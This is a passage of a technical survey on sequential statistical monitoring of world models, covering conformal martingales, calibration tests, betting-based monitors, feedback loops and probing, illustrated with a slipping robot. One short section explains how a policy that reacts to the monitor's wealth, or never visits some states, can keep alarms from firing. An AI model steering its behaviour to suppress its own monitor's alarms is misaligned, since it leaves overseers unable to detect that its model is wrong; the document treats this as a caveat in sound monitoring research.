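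If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, the weighted p-values are uniform again. An alarm from the main martingale therefore probably means that the relation has changed, unless the inputs have also changed, in which case they are probably too unfamiliar for reweighting to work.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they shifted the mix of people in a way that didn't hurt the predictions. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard conformal martingale raised a needless alarm and the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they brightened some of the images. Averaged over only five runs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at low and medium levels of brightening, but it did when 70% of the images had the strongest level. A shift is "mild" here if the monitor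 could adapt to it, and such a shift may still harm a particular system.

They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms. The weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average to detect the change, while a test that directly tracks how often the prediction intervals miss needed 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so adapting to harmless shifts barely slowed detection.

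### Is a moving robot exchangeable?

The main objection to using these tests on a world model is that data from a dynamical system aren't exchangeable even when the model is right. A robot in cell 4 will next be in cell 3 or 5, so the order of its positions matters. Ramdas and colleagues prove that if each term of a yes-or-no sequence depends only on a fixed number of previous terms, the sequence is exchangeable only when it is constant or its terms are independent with a fixed rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) also warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that measurements over time naturally depend on one another. Suppose the model correctly gives a slip rate of 0.20 on tiles and 0.30 on carpet, and the robot works on tiles in the morning and on carpet in the afternoon. Slips are more frequent in the afternoon, so a conformal test on them will eventually raise an alarm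 even though the model is correct.

Weighting doesn't remove the problem. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem in a later version, after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 exposed a gap. Under the corrected theorem, the distribution of a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot whose next position depends on its last one.

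The usual approach is to test the model's errors instead of the raw data. The simplest errors to use are residuals, the observed values minus the predicted ones. Residuals are exchangeable if they are independent and have the same spread everywhere, but not if the robot's errors are larger on carpet.

A model that gives full probabilities allows a better transformation, the probability integral transform (PIT). It replaces each observation with the probability the model gave to an outcome no larger than the one observed. Yes-or-no outcomes require added randomness. On tiles, a clean move becomes a random number between 0 and 0.80, and a slip becomes one between 0.80 and 1. On carpet, the dividing point is 0.70. If the model is right, the transformed values are uniform on both floors and independent of the past, so they are exchangeable even though the slips are not.

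One could then bet directly against uniformity, with no comparison group and no erosion. The conformal version, by contrast, avoids alarms about small, constant inaccuracies. If the robot works on one floor and always slips a little more often than the model predicts, the transformed values are not uniform but are still exchangeable, so the test keeps its false-alarm guarantee. However, the test also misses a model that was badly wrong from the first move, unless the calibration data come from a world that the model did fit.

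The transformation can also slow detection. In the wine experiment, the median delay was 199 wines for a PIT score based on the spread of predictions within the random forest, against 70 for the same forest's signed error. Vovk and colleagues suggest the cruder precaution of shuffling new observations in batches before testing them. Shuffling hides the dependence between neighbouring moves, but not the difference between a morning batch and an afternoon one. The monitor also has to wait for each batch to fill before it can raise an alarm.

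## How is a world model tested as a forecaster?

Before each move, the robot's model gives a probability of a slip, and then the robot either slips or doesn't. This is like a weather service announcing a 25% chance of rain. Meteorologists and economists judge forecasts from records of the stated probabilities and the outcomes, and their methods work for any world model that gives probabilities for the next observation.

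The statistician Philip Dawid called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he proposed that forecasters should be judged only by the forecasts they issued before each outcome and by the outcomes that followed. Their method does not matter, nor does what they would have forecast if earlier outcomes had been different. Dawid notes in *Prequential Analysis* that a model gets no credit for having memorised the data, because no observation contributes to its own forecast.

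Such a test needs no assumption about how the world produces its data, because the forecasts supply all the probabilities. If the model correctly forecasts slip probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 for three successive moves, the chance of three slips is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 1.5%. This is true even if the floor changes or one slip makes the next more likely, because a correct forecast takes the past into account. The conformal tests in the previous section, by contrast, assume exchangeability. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) even lets an adversary choose the true probability after seeing the forecast.

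### Calibration, the PIT and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If the model gives a slip probability of 0.25 for each of 400 moves, the robot should slip on about 100 of them.

For measurements, the probability integral transform (PIT) from the previous section extends this check to the whole forecast distribution. Suppose the model forecasts the length of each move as normal with a mean of 500 millimetres and a standard deviation of 10. If the robot moves 510 millimetres, the PIT is 0.84, because the model gave an 84% chance to a move no longer than that. If the forecasts are wrong, the PIT values are no longer uniform, and the shape of their histogram points to the error:

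| True distribution of moves | PIT below 0.1 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 500, standard deviation 10 | 10% | 10% | flat | none |
| Mean 510, standard deviation 10 | 1% | 39% | skewed | too low |
| Mean 500, standard deviation 20 | 26% | 26% | U-shaped | too narrow |
| Mean 500, standard deviation 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | humped | too wide |

A scoring rule grades each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the robot's true slip rate in wind is 0.45, a forecast of 0.45 scores 0.2475 on average and a forecast of 0.25 scores 0.2875. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper, because in this example a forecast of 0.45 would average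 0.495, while a forecast that the robot never slips would average 0.45.

Another proper rule is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the log likelihood ratio that CUSUM adds up.

### Betting against calibration

One can bet against uniform PIT values just as against conformal p-values. For example, the fair bet f(z) = 2z multiplies the wealth by 1.68 when the PIT is 0.84 and by 0.6 when it is 0.3. With this bet, the wealth grows in the long run if the forecasts are too low.

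The bettor usually doesn't know the error in advance, so *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) estimates f from the earlier PIT values. One version uses beta distributions, which can be skewed, U-shaped or humped, and another uses a smoothed histogram. The bettor always holds back a small share of the money to avoid going broke on a single surprise.

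In simulations with 360 observations, the betting tests detected errors about as often as classical tests if the bettor could stop when their wealth reached 20. They had less power if only the final wealth counted. The classical Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was better at detecting bias but worse at detecting forecasts that were too narrow or too wide.

Forecasts several steps ahead need more care, because the outcome of one forecast is still unknown when the forecaster issues the next. For forecasts three days ahead, Arnold and colleagues run three accounts, each betting on every third day, and average them. The average no longer has the usual guarantee at every moment, so a safe threshold for continuous checking rises from 20 to about 60.

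They applied the method to weather forecasts for 22 German stations from 2009 to early 2014. For one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin, the histogram for the whole period looks nearly flat and the final wealth is close to zero, but the wealth had exceeded ten million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction around that time, so the two errors cancelled in the histogram. The wealth then fell because the bettor was still betting on the old bias. The peak still justifies rejecting calibration, with an error probability of at most one in ten million. For similar reasons, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends tracking e-values over time as well as looking at histograms.

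The wealth curve can also show when a model is wrong. On the island of Helgoland, the bettor mostly gained in the first half of each year, because the temperature forecasts were too low then and fairly good in the second half. The forecasters had fitted separate corrections for April to September and for October to March, and those periods don't match the pattern of errors.

### Is another model better?

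Engineers often have to choose between imperfect models. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at every step. Under the Brier score, the model's slip forecast of 0.25 is at least as good as a rival's 0.45 whenever the true rate is at most 0.35, the midpoint. The fair odds must therefore allow for a slip rate of 0.35. A bettor who expects a rate of 0.45 multiplies their wealth by 0.45/0.35 = 1.29 after a slip and by 0.55/0.65 = 0.85 after a clean move. In the wind, their wealth takes about 140 moves to reach 20, against 32 for a direct bet against the model. The comparison is slower because it counts against the model only when the rival is better. At a true rate of 0.30, for example, the model's forecast is wrong but still closer than its rival's.

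Rejecting the hypothesis that a rival forecaster is never better shows only that the rival was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is much worse than another on six days of the week and slightly better on Sundays. With enough data, a good test will reject the hypothesis, although almost nobody would prefer that forecaster. They instead test the average difference in scores, using a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference at its moment. The method requires bounded scores but doesn't assume that the data are stationary or independent.

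One study compared probabilities from betting odds with those of the website FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 American baseball games. The odds had the better average Brier score, with an estimated advantage of between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the e-value against the hypothesis that they were no better was 2,979. The interval for the advantage excluded zero only after roughly 10,000 games, so a small difference in quality can take a very long time to establish.

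### Alignment monitoring

Henzinger and colleagues apply this technique to the models that engineers use in formal verification. Their alignment monitor, introduced in the first section, scores the model's forecast of each next state and keeps an interval around the average score so far. The interval estimates the average expected score, meaning the score that the model's forecasts so far would earn on average under the true distributions. After t steps, its half-width is

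ε = (√(2.13 N g + 1.76 σ² g²) + 1.33 σ g) / t, with g = 2 log(π log N / √6) + log(2/δ),

where N is the sum of squared deviations of each score from the previous average (or 1 if that is larger), σ is the range of the scores and δ is the allowed error probability. The half-width shrinks roughly as 1/√t.

The robot's Brier score, summed over both outcomes, averages 0.375 if the model is right and 0.575 in the wind. With δ = 0.05, the interval's half-width after 1,000 windy moves is about 0.09. If the wind has blown from the start, the interval typically excludes 0.375 after about 280 moves. If the wind starts after 1,000 calm moves, this takes about 470 more moves, and after 10,000 calm moves it takes about 1,100 more, because the average still includes every calm move. The bettor who knew the windy rate needed far fewer moves, but the interval requires no guess about the change and shows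 how large the error is.

The monitor stores only three numbers, and each step takes about 260 microseconds even with a million possible next states.

A score of 0.575 is hard to interpret without a comparison. A second version of the monitor therefore estimates the average difference in expected score between the model and a reference model, and picks the better one when the interval for that difference excludes zero. The reference could be a cautious model that engineers already trust, or a crude one that gives every state the same probability.

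Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight Markov chains, systems that jump at random between states, from the benchmark suite of the verification tool PRISM. They corrupted each chain in two ways. One added random noise of up to 0.05 to the transition probabilities, and the other inverted them, so that likely transitions became unlikely. They ran each experiment five times for 1,000 steps.

| Reference model | Noisy model | Inverted model |
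|---|---|---|
| The true chain | reference better on 5 chains after 71–105 steps, undecided on 3 | reference better on all 8 after 29–52 steps |
| Equal probability for every possible successor | noisy model better on 4 after 113–175 steps, reference better on 4 after 127–351 | reference better on all 8 after 33–54 steps |
| Equal probability for every state | noisy model better on 7 after 63–562 steps, undecided on 1 | reference better on all 8 after 41–78 steps |

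The monitor caught severe errors within 100 steps but missed some mild ones for the whole run, even with the truth as the reference. The models were wrong from the first step, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the monitor takes to detect a later change.

An average weights every transition equally, but a safety proof may depend on only a few. In one example, the proof relies on a set of three states that the system can never leave under the model. A third version of the monitor gives predictions from those states a weight of 1 and all others 0.1. It also weights outcomes, giving transitions out of the set a weight of 1 and all others 0.05. It reweights the forecast in the same proportions, which keeps the score proper for the outcomes that carry weight.

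On this example, the weighted monitor distinguished the wrong model from the true one sooner than the plain average did, although its interval narrowed more slowly. In a second example, about fairness in bank loans, the model was wrong only in places that didn't affect the fairness property, and the weighted monitor correctly found no difference. Henzinger and colleagues tried the weights only on these two toy chains, and they say they have no systematic way to derive weights from a safety specification. If an engineer gave a crucial transition a low weight and the model was wrong about that transition, the interval would be falsely reassuring.

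### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which instead tests whether the distribution of PIT values stays the same, whatever its shape. It turns the PIT values into conformal p-values and bets on each new p-value using a 100-bin histogram of the earlier ones. It splits the bettor's money among possible start times, as in the earlier section on betting, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. After an alarm, it also estimates when the change happened.

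A model that has always been overconfident by the same amount therefore triggers no alarm, except by chance. This suits operators who already know about a constant error and have accounted for it. But PITMonitor, like other conformal tests, can't detect a wind that has blown since the first move. Operators could also run a test of uniformity, giving each test half of the allowed false-alarm probability.

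Farran trained a neural network on a synthetic prediction task and monitored it on 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, a standard drift detector that adapts the length of its data window.

| Change | PITMonitor: detected | Mean delay | ADWIN: detected | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 96.2% | 77 | 99.1% | 27 |
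| Gradual, over 500 observations | 96.2% | 189 | 99.1% | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three abrupt steps | 96.2% | 1,919 | 99.1% | 115 |

In the other 3.8% of streams, PITMonitor had already raised a false alarm, so it missed no changes in the streams where it was still running. The long delay for local drift suggests that most alarms came after the third step, when the change affected the largest part of the input space. ADWIN was faster in every case and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% over 2,500 observations. But its guarantee covers a single window, so false alarms can accumulate in a longer run.

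PITMonitor also raises an alarm if the model becomes better calibrated, so operators have to inspect the PIT histogram afterwards. After a long calm period, its histogram adapts more slowly to a new pattern, so the signal may fade, as in other conformal tests, before the bettor can exploit it.

### What a calibrated forecast can hide

Suppose the robot slips on 5% of moves on still days and 45% on windy days, and half of all days are windy. A model that always predicts a 25% chance of a slip matches the overall slip rate exactly, because its errors on the two kinds of day cancel over a year. But the chance of three slips in a row at the ledge is 9.1% on a windy day and 4.6% averaged over all days. That average is almost three times the certified 1.6%.

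A proper score exposes the problem if there is a better forecaster to compare with. Someone with a wind gauge who forecasts 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the wind, has an average Brier score of 0.1475, against 0.1875 for the constant forecast. These forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0 or 1, and proper scores reward both sharpness and calibration. A bettor could also detect the windy days from how slips cluster.

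A forecaster can be wrong without its PIT values clustering. Arnold and colleagues describe one whose PIT values are exactly uniform and independent of each other, although every forecast is wrong. The next value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the present value. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose up or down, then issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted by 1 in that direction. The forecast's mean is always off by half a standard deviation, but the errors in the two directions balance exactly, so no test that uses only the PIT values can detect them, however long it runs. A bettor who also looks at the forecasts can detect them by betting on lower values whenever the forecast is shifted upwards.

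### Passing a test without knowing anything

The most troubling possibility is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the world could pass the test by adjusting the forecasts. No fixed rule can do this in every possible world because, as Oakes (1985) observed, it could rain at some rate other than *a* on the days when the forecaster announces a probability of *a*.

In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can avoid this problem. The probability of rain may depend on the forecaster's method, but it must be fixed before the forecaster draws the actual forecast. Their method becomes approximately calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of the weather.

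Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test with a fixed end date. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes a test with probability 95%. The test can be treated as a game between a forecaster trying to pass and an opponent who chooses the true probabilities to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, they could announce the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised plan therefore does essentially as well against every strategy, even when the forecaster doesn't know which one the opponent chose. This covers the betting tests above if they stop at a set date.

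The robot's model doesn't benefit from this, because its forecast of 0.25 is fixed and the wind will refute it. The results matter more for a model that keeps adjusting its forecasts to its own record. Choe and Ramdas included an algorithm of this kind, K29, which is designed to give calibrated forecasts from past outcomes alone. On the baseball games, its average Brier score was worse than that of the betting odds by about 0.0115, and a constant forecast of 50% was worse by only 0.0091. (They rescaled K29's forecasts so that the two teams' chances added up to 1, which may have spoiled some of its calibration.)

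One way to make a test better at exposing ignorant forecasters is to compare them with an informed rival. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the truth, a likelihood-ratio test between them will rarely favour the other unless their forecasts become close. Another way is to restrict the theories that forecasters may propose. Sandroni's argument assumes that they may propose any probabilities, and later work found tests that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass under suitable restrictions.

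A third way is to require the forecaster's complete theory in advance, including its forecasts for histories that may never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests of complete theories can expose an ignorant forecaster, but these tests can't have a fixed deadline, so they have little practical use for an operator. A safety proof requires a complete model anyway, because a verifier can't calculate the risk of a fall from forecasts that the forecaster hasn't made yet.

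## What changes when the system's own actions produce the data?

The robot's model forecasts the results of moves the robot chooses, whereas a weather forecaster has no influence on the weather. Each choice affects where the robot goes next, and so what the monitor observes. Statisticians call this a closed loop. The robot may also respond to the monitor, for instance by avoiding left moves once evidence of wind builds up.

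### Why the bet stays fair

Suppose the bettor has 10 units before the next move. If the robot goes left, the multipliers are 1.8 after a slip and 0.733 after a clean move, as before. The wind blows to the right, so right moves slip only 5% of the time. For a right move, the bettor therefore uses 0.2 after a slip and 1.267 after a clean move. If the model is right, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 on average, so the expected wealth after the move is 10 units whichever way the robot goes.

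The limit on false alarms holds for every policy (a rule for choosing actions), because Ville's inequality requires only that the expected wealth never rises. The robot may choose actions at random, follow a plan, or look at the bettor's wealth before acting. Since the model describes only what follows an action, not which action comes next, Kurečka and colleagues place no constraint on the actions in their proofs.

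The model's probability must be right given everything that influenced the choice of action. Suppose half the floor is wet, with a slip rate of 0.40, and half is dry, with a rate of 0.10, so the average is 0.25. If the robot uses a camera to cross only dry patches, it slips on 10% of its moves. A forecast of 0.25 is then wrong for those moves, and a bettor can profit from the error.

Some tests that allow stopping at any time still assume a fixed source of data. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) separates these from "adaptively anytime valid" tests, which allow the source to change in response to the past. Wealth processes built from bets that are fair at every step are adaptively anytime valid.

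### An alarm that feeds itself

Tests that assume exchangeable data lose their guarantee in a closed loop. As an earlier section showed, moving from tiles to carpet can set off a conformal test even when the model is right, and the robot's own choice of route can cause that move.

The system in Han and Qu's *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) uses a filter to correct the forecasts of pretrained time-series models while it runs. A conformal martingale tracks the filter's errors, and each alarm makes the filter adapt more strongly, which changes the errors that follow. The false-alarm limit was 5%, so at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncontaminated real data should have had a false alarm, but all 135 did.

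The real data may have contained genuine changes, so a synthetic test is stronger evidence. Han and Qu fed the full system a fixed smooth pattern plus independent noise, with no change, and it raised an alarm within the first 67 steps in all 60 runs. The same martingale raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent random scores, so the code was sound and the loop itself produced the data that broke the assumption. Switching to e-detectors did not help, because they raised alarms in all 135 real-data runs at every threshold tried.

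The alarms also made the forecasts worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, the system's forecasting error reached 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the error exceeded the experiment's failure limit in all six runs.

Conformal methods can be repaired for some feedback loops. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) gives a procedure for deriving the right weights, including for shifts caused by an AI agent's own choices, but it requires specifying the data distribution first. A world model already specifies the distribution of each next state, so it is simpler to bet directly against its predictions.

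### Betting against an uncertainty set

The bets above are fair only if the slip rate is exactly 0.25. The robust version of the robot's model allows any rate from 0.15 to 0.35 in either direction, so a fair bet must have an expected multiplier of at most 1 at each of those rates.

In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, the multiplier for right moves is 1.1 after a clean move and 0.4 after a slip. The admissible slip rate that favours the bettor most is 0.15, where the multiplier averages 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the bettor needs about 67 right moves to reach 20 units.

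The scale construction is one of two general ways to make a bet fair for the whole set. It divides the multipliers by their largest expected value. For the robot's original left bet this value is 0.35 × 1.8 + 0.65 × 0.733 = 1.107, so the multipliers become 1.63 and 0.66. The bet is now fair, but it slowly loses money even in the wind.

The other method starts from the slip rate that the bettor believes in. It finds the admissible rate closest to that belief, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and bets the ratio of the two. Statisticians call this a reverse information projection. For the robot, a bettor who knows the wind gets:

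| Direction | Slip rate in wind | Closest admissible rate | Multiplier after a slip | Multiplier after a clean move | Growth rate | Moves to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 141 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 0.051 | 59 |

If the bettor believes the rate is 0.30, which the model allows, the closest allowed rate is 0.30 itself and both multipliers are 1. The bettor then doesn't bet, which is the best choice when the model is right.

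### Could another kind of monitor be faster?

For some hypotheses, such as a constant but unknown slip rate, no useful fair bet exists, so testing them requires an e-process. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a polytopic robust model, where each uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. Interval models like the robot's are polytopic. For every monitor with a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on any sequence of observations the model allows.

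If the hypothesis is that every move has the same slip rate, the evidence against it may be in the order of the slips. A robust model constrains each move separately, so the true rate may change from one move to the next as long as it stays within the set. All the evidence against a robust model therefore comes from individual moves, which is the kind of evidence a bettor collects.

The proof has two steps. First, any valid monitor can be written as an e-process that is 0 until the alarm and 1/α afterwards, as explained earlier. Second, the processes that a robust model admits have a closure property: following one of them for a while and then switching to a mixture with another produces another admissible process. An existing theorem about e-processes therefore gives a single wealth process that is fair under all the admissible processes and at least as large as the e-process. The theorem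 doesn't specify which bets to place, and that choice determines how long detection takes.

### What the bettor should look at

Kurečka and colleagues compare several bettors in a 13-cell corridor where the wind has blown from the start and the robot chooses left 90% of the time. The threshold is 20.

| What the bettor uses | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true windy probabilities (an ideal that no real monitor can match) | 130 |
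| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | 2,100 |
| Only the probabilities the model gave to the possible outcomes | 650 with the best fixed setting, 1,200 when learning it |
| The model's probabilities and the cell coordinates | 175 with the best fixed setting, 350 when learning it |

The second bettor's estimates eventually converge to the truth, but it must learn 26 of them, even though the wind is the same in every cell. The coordinate-based bettor can describe the wind as a single tendency to end up further right, so evidence from one cell counts in all the others.

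The third bettor uses scores like those of the alignment monitor from the previous section, which depend on how probable the observed outcome was under the model, not on whether it lay to the left or the right. With 90% left moves, the outcome that is less likely under the model occurs on 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 41% of moves. That is above the 35% the model allows, so the bettor can gain by betting on that outcome, but even the best bet of this kind needs about 380 steps.

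If the robot goes left and right equally often, the less likely outcome occurs on 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 25% of moves, as the model predicts, because the extra slips to the right cancel the missing slips to the left. A bettor who sees only the scores can't profit, however long the robot runs. One who also knows the direction of each move can profit by betting on slips after left moves and on clean moves after right ones. Whether the wind can be detected from the scores alone therefore depends on how the robot moves.

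### Letting the money find the right bet

Kurečka and colleagues propose a mixture of linear monitors, which splits the initial unit of money among 300 accounts. Each account has its own fixed rule, drawn at random. The rule multiplies the features of each possible outcome by fixed numbers, adds the products and exponentiates the sum to get a weight. Either construction then turns the weights into a fair bet. Money accumulates in the accounts whose rules suit the real world, and the total across accounts is the wealth of a single bettor who places fair bets.

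They prove that the log wealth of such a mixture is never further behind that of any fixed rule θ than

‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + d log(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

where d is the number of features, B their largest size, T the number of moves and σ the spread of the random rules. With two features of size at most 1, σ = 1 and a rule of length 1, this is 14.6 after 350 moves. The actual loss in the corridor was only about 3, which was still enough to double the detection time from 175 to 350 steps. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of T, the loss matters less and less as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. It applies to an exact average over all rules and not to 300 samples, but the false-alarm guarantee holds for both.

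### The larger experiment

The main experiment has 925 cases, built from five windy grids and 18 Markov chains with up to 18.8 million states. The researchers distorted the chain models in nine ways, such as swapping the most and least likely transitions, and left the wind out of the grid models. Some models were simple and others robust. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

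In the 148 cases where the model was valid, no monitor raised false alarms in more than 5% of runs. The researchers measured detection in the 835 cases with an altered model, using only the 210,221 runs in which an ideal bettor who knew the truth raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these runs, the score-based monitor 15.8% and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. The mixture was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of runs and slower in 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties.

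Adding coordinates made a larger difference. In the grid cases, the mixture with coordinates detected the wind in nearly twice as many runs as the mixture without them, and in 5.6 times as many as the transition-by-transition monitor. Engineers who know what kind of error to expect should probably choose features that reflect it, since a poor choice delays detection but doesn't invalidate the test.

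The agents in the grids moved at random and didn't respond to the monitor, so the experiment did not test validity under a reactive policy, which depends on the proof. The models were also wrong from the first step. Kurečka and colleagues note that their bets can be turned into an e-detector for later changes, but they did not test one.

### How behaviour can hide a change

A policy can prevent true alarms, though it can't cause extra false ones. If the robot never enters the far end of the corridor, the test never settles a bet there. A policy that reacts to the test's wealth can be worse. Suppose the robot's planner penalizes high wealth and keeps the robot still whenever the wealth reaches 15. The wealth is then very unlikely to reach the threshold of 20, whatever the wind does.

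Good control can accidentally have the same effect. A wheeled robot may keep to its lane by steering harder as the wind rises, so a monitor that records only its position finds nothing unusual. If the monitor also receives the steering commands, the bettor can detect the mismatch between where such a hard turn should have taken the robot and where it went.

Knowing the commands is not always enough to identify a fault. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulates a system that feedback holds near a target, and the fault could not be identified reliably from normal operation. This is presumably because all the candidate models predict nearly the same thing when a system barely moves. Large commands can hide faults too. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) shows that a stronger command makes a fault harder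 to detect if it widens the detector's margin for uncertainty faster than it enlarges the fault's effect.

### Probing

*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) explains the distinction between passive diagnosis, which uses data from routine operation, and active diagnosis, which adds a test signal solely to reveal faults. The choice of signal can greatly affect how long detection takes. In one simulation in *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024), some constant inputs exposed a fault in one step, while others took 42 steps or more.

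In the robot's case, a right move provides more than twice as much evidence of wind as a left one. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) proves that in general, to first order, no method can detect a change faster than one that always takes the most informative action. Choosing that action every time requires already knowing what the changed world is like. The paper's algorithm occasionally tries every action and shifts towards those that prove informative, and its delay matches this limit on speed when false alarms are rare. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same first-order optimum for a monitor that can read only one of many data streams at a time.

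These results depend on a sensible limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) criticises earlier work that limited only the chance of a false alarm before a fixed time m. Under that rule, a monitor could always raise an alarm at m + 1 and count as having no delay for any later change.

Probing slows the robot when it needs to go left. In calm air, each left move gains half a cell on average (0.75 − 0.25). Making every fifth move a right move reduces the detection time in the wind from 141 moves to 111, but it reduces the robot's progress in calm air by 40%. In the wind, each left move gains only a tenth of a cell, so the same probing would make the robot drift backwards. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes this trade-off between detection and reward and proposes a policy with two thresholds.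 For the robot, the lower threshold could start the probing and the upper one could raise the alarm.

Suppose the robot works normally until the bettor's wealth reaches 3, then moves right until the wealth reaches 20. If the wind has blown from the start, the first stage takes about 52 moves and the second about 37, for a total of 89. If the model is right, Ville's inequality implies that at most one run in three ever reaches 3, so in most calm runs the robot never interrupts its work. The guarantee at 20 still holds because the robot chooses each probe using only the past. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) relies on the same property to let an auditor choose each new test based on earlier results.

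A late alarm also means that the system goes on using the wrong controller (*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, 2022). But probing to detect a change sooner can be dangerous. The quickest way to learn about the wind at the ledge is to go there, and the safety proof may not cover a detour made only to collect evidence. The 2024 simulation of the feedback-controlled system kept its test signal within a small limit, so the outputs still roughly followed their targets, and it identified the fault after 400 steps.

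### Learned world models

The systems so far had models with explicit probabilities. Many robots instead use neural networks that learn to predict camera images or sensor readings, and their prediction error is the obvious alarm signal. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried this signal with DreamerV3, which trains a world model and a policy together. Their monitor predicts the next 16 steps, waits for them to happen, and averages the errors.

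When researchers raised gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, the model's prediction error rose each time the figure fell. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly. A simulated robot arm shows how hard it is to set a threshold. After they tripled a gear ratio in its elbow, the smoothed error rose from 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had already reached 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was fetching a ball. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault would have raised a false alarm. A betting test avoids this problem because it compares each outcome with the spread the model expected at that moment. The researchers also found changes they couldn't distinguish from noise, and they warn that a large error doesn't necessarily mean danger.

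Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid setting a threshold. They measure how surprising each new image is, given the network's memory of what came before. They raise an alarm if this surprise exceeds the amount by which the image improves the guess the same network makes with its memory erased. The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every test on games and simulated robots. The delay in detecting a change ranged from almost zero to more than 100 steps, depending on the change.

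An older method that feeds prediction errors into a CUSUM was faster on some robot tasks, but its false-positive rate reached 68% on one of them. A CUSUM's guarantee holds only when it sums log likelihood ratios, so it doesn't cover raw errors with a hand-tuned threshold. The 1% false-positive rate is also measured rather than guaranteed, and if it counts individual steps, it still allows about one false alarm every 100 steps.

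The policy also affects what a model learns. In one test, an agent had always crossed a room from left to right, so it had hardly ever seen the back of the door. When it later saw the back, the monitor flagged the door as a change in the world. Detection accuracy was 49% and rose to 91% when the researchers trained the agent from both sides.

### Thresholds from successful runs

Robotics researchers often set the alarm threshold with a conformal method. They record N successful runs, take the highest score in each, and use the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these peaks. With 20 runs and α = 10%, this is the 19th smallest. If all runs are exchangeable, the peak of a new successful run is equally likely to have any of 21 ranks. It exceeds the threshold in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm during that run is 2/21, or 9.5%.

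*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states that this guarantee holds for each successful run and each camera if the runs are exchangeable. On four surgical tasks, the wrist-camera monitor caught 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms. Averaged across four trainings of the network, it caught 93.4% with 4.7% false alarms. The alarm came about a second after the failure began.

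A guarantee per run is much weaker than a lifetime guarantee, because false alarms accumulate from run to run, as they did with the daily 5% test. Small calibration sets also limit the guarantee. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated on seven successful runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables, which can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 8. They concede that wear, sensor drift and changing conditions break exchangeability in real use.

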